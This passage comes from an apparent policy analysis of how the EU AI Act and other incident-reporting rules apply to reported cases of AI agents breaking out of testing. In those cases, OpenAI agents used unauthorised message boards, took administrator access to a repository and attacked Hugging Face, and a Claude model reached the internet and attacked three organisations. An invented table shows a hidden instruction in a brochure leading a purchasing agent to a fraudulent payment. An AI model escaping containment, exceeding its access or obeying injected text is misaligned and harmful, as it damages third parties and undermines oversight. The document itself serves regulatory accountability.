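Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack during the July tests probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release or entry into service, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. In this case, the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters considers the gap structural, since developers carry out their most demanding tests before release. He suggests that the Commission close it through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting channel, and points out that independent aviation investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

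The opposing view is based on the developer's wider duties. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's thinking said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A developer with models on the EU market has to assess and reduce the risks of those models throughout their lives. If it tests such a model again after release, the exemption for activity "prior to" release does not cover that test.

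Pistillo, who wrote before the incidents, partly supports each side. He reads the exemption as ending once a company starts using a system internally, so a developer couldn't avoid the Act by calling every internal use research. He also thinks the separate exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research is narrow and doesn't cover research aimed at improving products. But he accepts that experiments and testing before a model enters service don't by themselves trigger the Act.

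Another argument for coverage is that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents contained.

Küsters's reading seems right for the research model, at least if OpenAI was only testing it and not yet using it. It is less convincing for any model already on the EU market, which may include GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. Because the two models worked on the same tasks and used the same message board, it would be odd if a developer had to document one agent's part in an attack but could delete the record of the agent it was helping.

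### The Commission's inquiries

On July 31, 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their agents, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that its first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers test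 their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. According to Stanciuc's article of December 6, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

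Formal proceedings would probably force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption. They could also show how much a regulator can learn about tests that took place months before it asked. OpenAI voluntarily let METR see more than a thousand transcripts, and the AI Office might get fewer by using its legal powers.

### Describing a long course of action

Incident forms work best when one product fails at one time. Sidhu and colleagues examined a Commission template that has fields for details such as a serial or batch number and the software version, and includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" It also has fields for start and end dates but defines neither. The OpenAI incident might have started in May, when agents in training were already using unauthorised message boards; on June 26, when a model gained administrator access to the repository; or on July 11,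 when agents began attacking Hugging Face. The choice of start date changes how long OpenAI appears to have had to notice.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue that existing reporting schemes do not adequately capture incidents involving agents. With input from 23 experts from universities and industry, they list what a report should contain. It would describe both the tools available to the agent and those it used, both the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it exercised, and both the planned arrangement of agents and the one that formed in practice. It would also record everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, and who delegated the task to it.

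An invented fraud shows what these fields add:

| Date | Event | Proposed field |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A purchasing agent reads a supplier's brochure with a hidden instruction | Source of the data |
| March 3 | It saves a note that this supplier's invoices are already approved | Changes to memory |
| June 18 | It passes the note to a payment agent | Messages between agents |
| October 12 | The payment agent sends €400,000 to a fraudster without asking anyone | Tool use and actual autonomy |

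Someone filling in a simple form might report only that an agent had paid a false invoice on October 12, and leave out the cause, which dated from seven months earlier. A company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the first two entries in September. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of this problem with the AI Act's minimum retention period for high-risk systems.

This story fits the Code's form, which must include a chain of events and a root cause. California requires only a short description, which does not have to include such an account. On either form, developers cannot report steps that nobody recorded, and even the Code does not require them to link each step to a log entry that an investigator could check.

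A form also can't hold the full record of a large incident, and officials wouldn't want a report to include, for example, every message from the OpenAI agents' board. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company logs from the part it discloses, so a report could contain a summary and an inventory of the evidence the company has preserved. The inventory would give the number of transcripts, the dates they cover, any known gaps and a hash of the files, so that officials could see what existed and ask for it.

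The experts' list needs more work before it becomes a legal form. It was designed for attacks on agents, although Pustozerova and colleagues think its description of the agent might also suit the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. They leave open which fields should be compulsory and how long before and after an incident a company should log. They also list authentication tokens, the digital keys an agent uses to log in. A report should identify the key without reproducing it, because someone who read the report could otherwise use the key to get into the system.

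### Cost, secrecy and security

Developers' most practical objection is duplication. One incident could require three reports with different contents, due within 72 hours in New York, five days under the EU's Code and 15 days in California. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers that had signed the Code as complying with the state's own requirements. Meta refused to sign the Code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

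A shared form would resolve much of the first complaint, and regulators could agree on one even if they defined incidents differently. The safety chapter's drafters also wanted the Code to have a narrow scope. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have these duties and urged the Commission to adjust the compute threshold before it covered hundreds of models. Smaller companies can follow simplified procedures.

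Storage cost is a poor reason for these developers to delete test transcripts. If 50,000 agents each produced five million tokens, at about four bytes a token, the transcripts would total about one terabyte. Reviewing them and removing personal data would cost far more than storing them, but a developer could wait to do this until somebody needed the records. Keeping transcripts from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would cost much more and cause a much greater loss of privacy.

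Trade secrets are a more serious concern. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models and what it plans to release. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information. They also warn that companies afraid of exposure may report less, and cite problems with verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.

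The laws already meet part of this objection. The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which make reporting compulsory but also require identifying details to be removed and protect honest reporters from punishment. The Code offers some protection by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it gives no immunity, and a developer facing a fine of 3 percent of its turnover may still write as little as it can.

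Security is the best reason not to send everything to a regulator. A transcript of a successful attack may contain stolen passwords and working instructions for repeating it, and an archive of such transcripts would be an obvious target. Developers could keep the files in encrypted storage under a preservation order, give the regulator only the inventory and hashes, and let inspectors read the files on site.

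The same approach could work for a dangerous model. A law could require a developer to keep the model after a serious incident but block access to it, as OpenAI apparently did, and could let the regulator decide when investigators may run it again.
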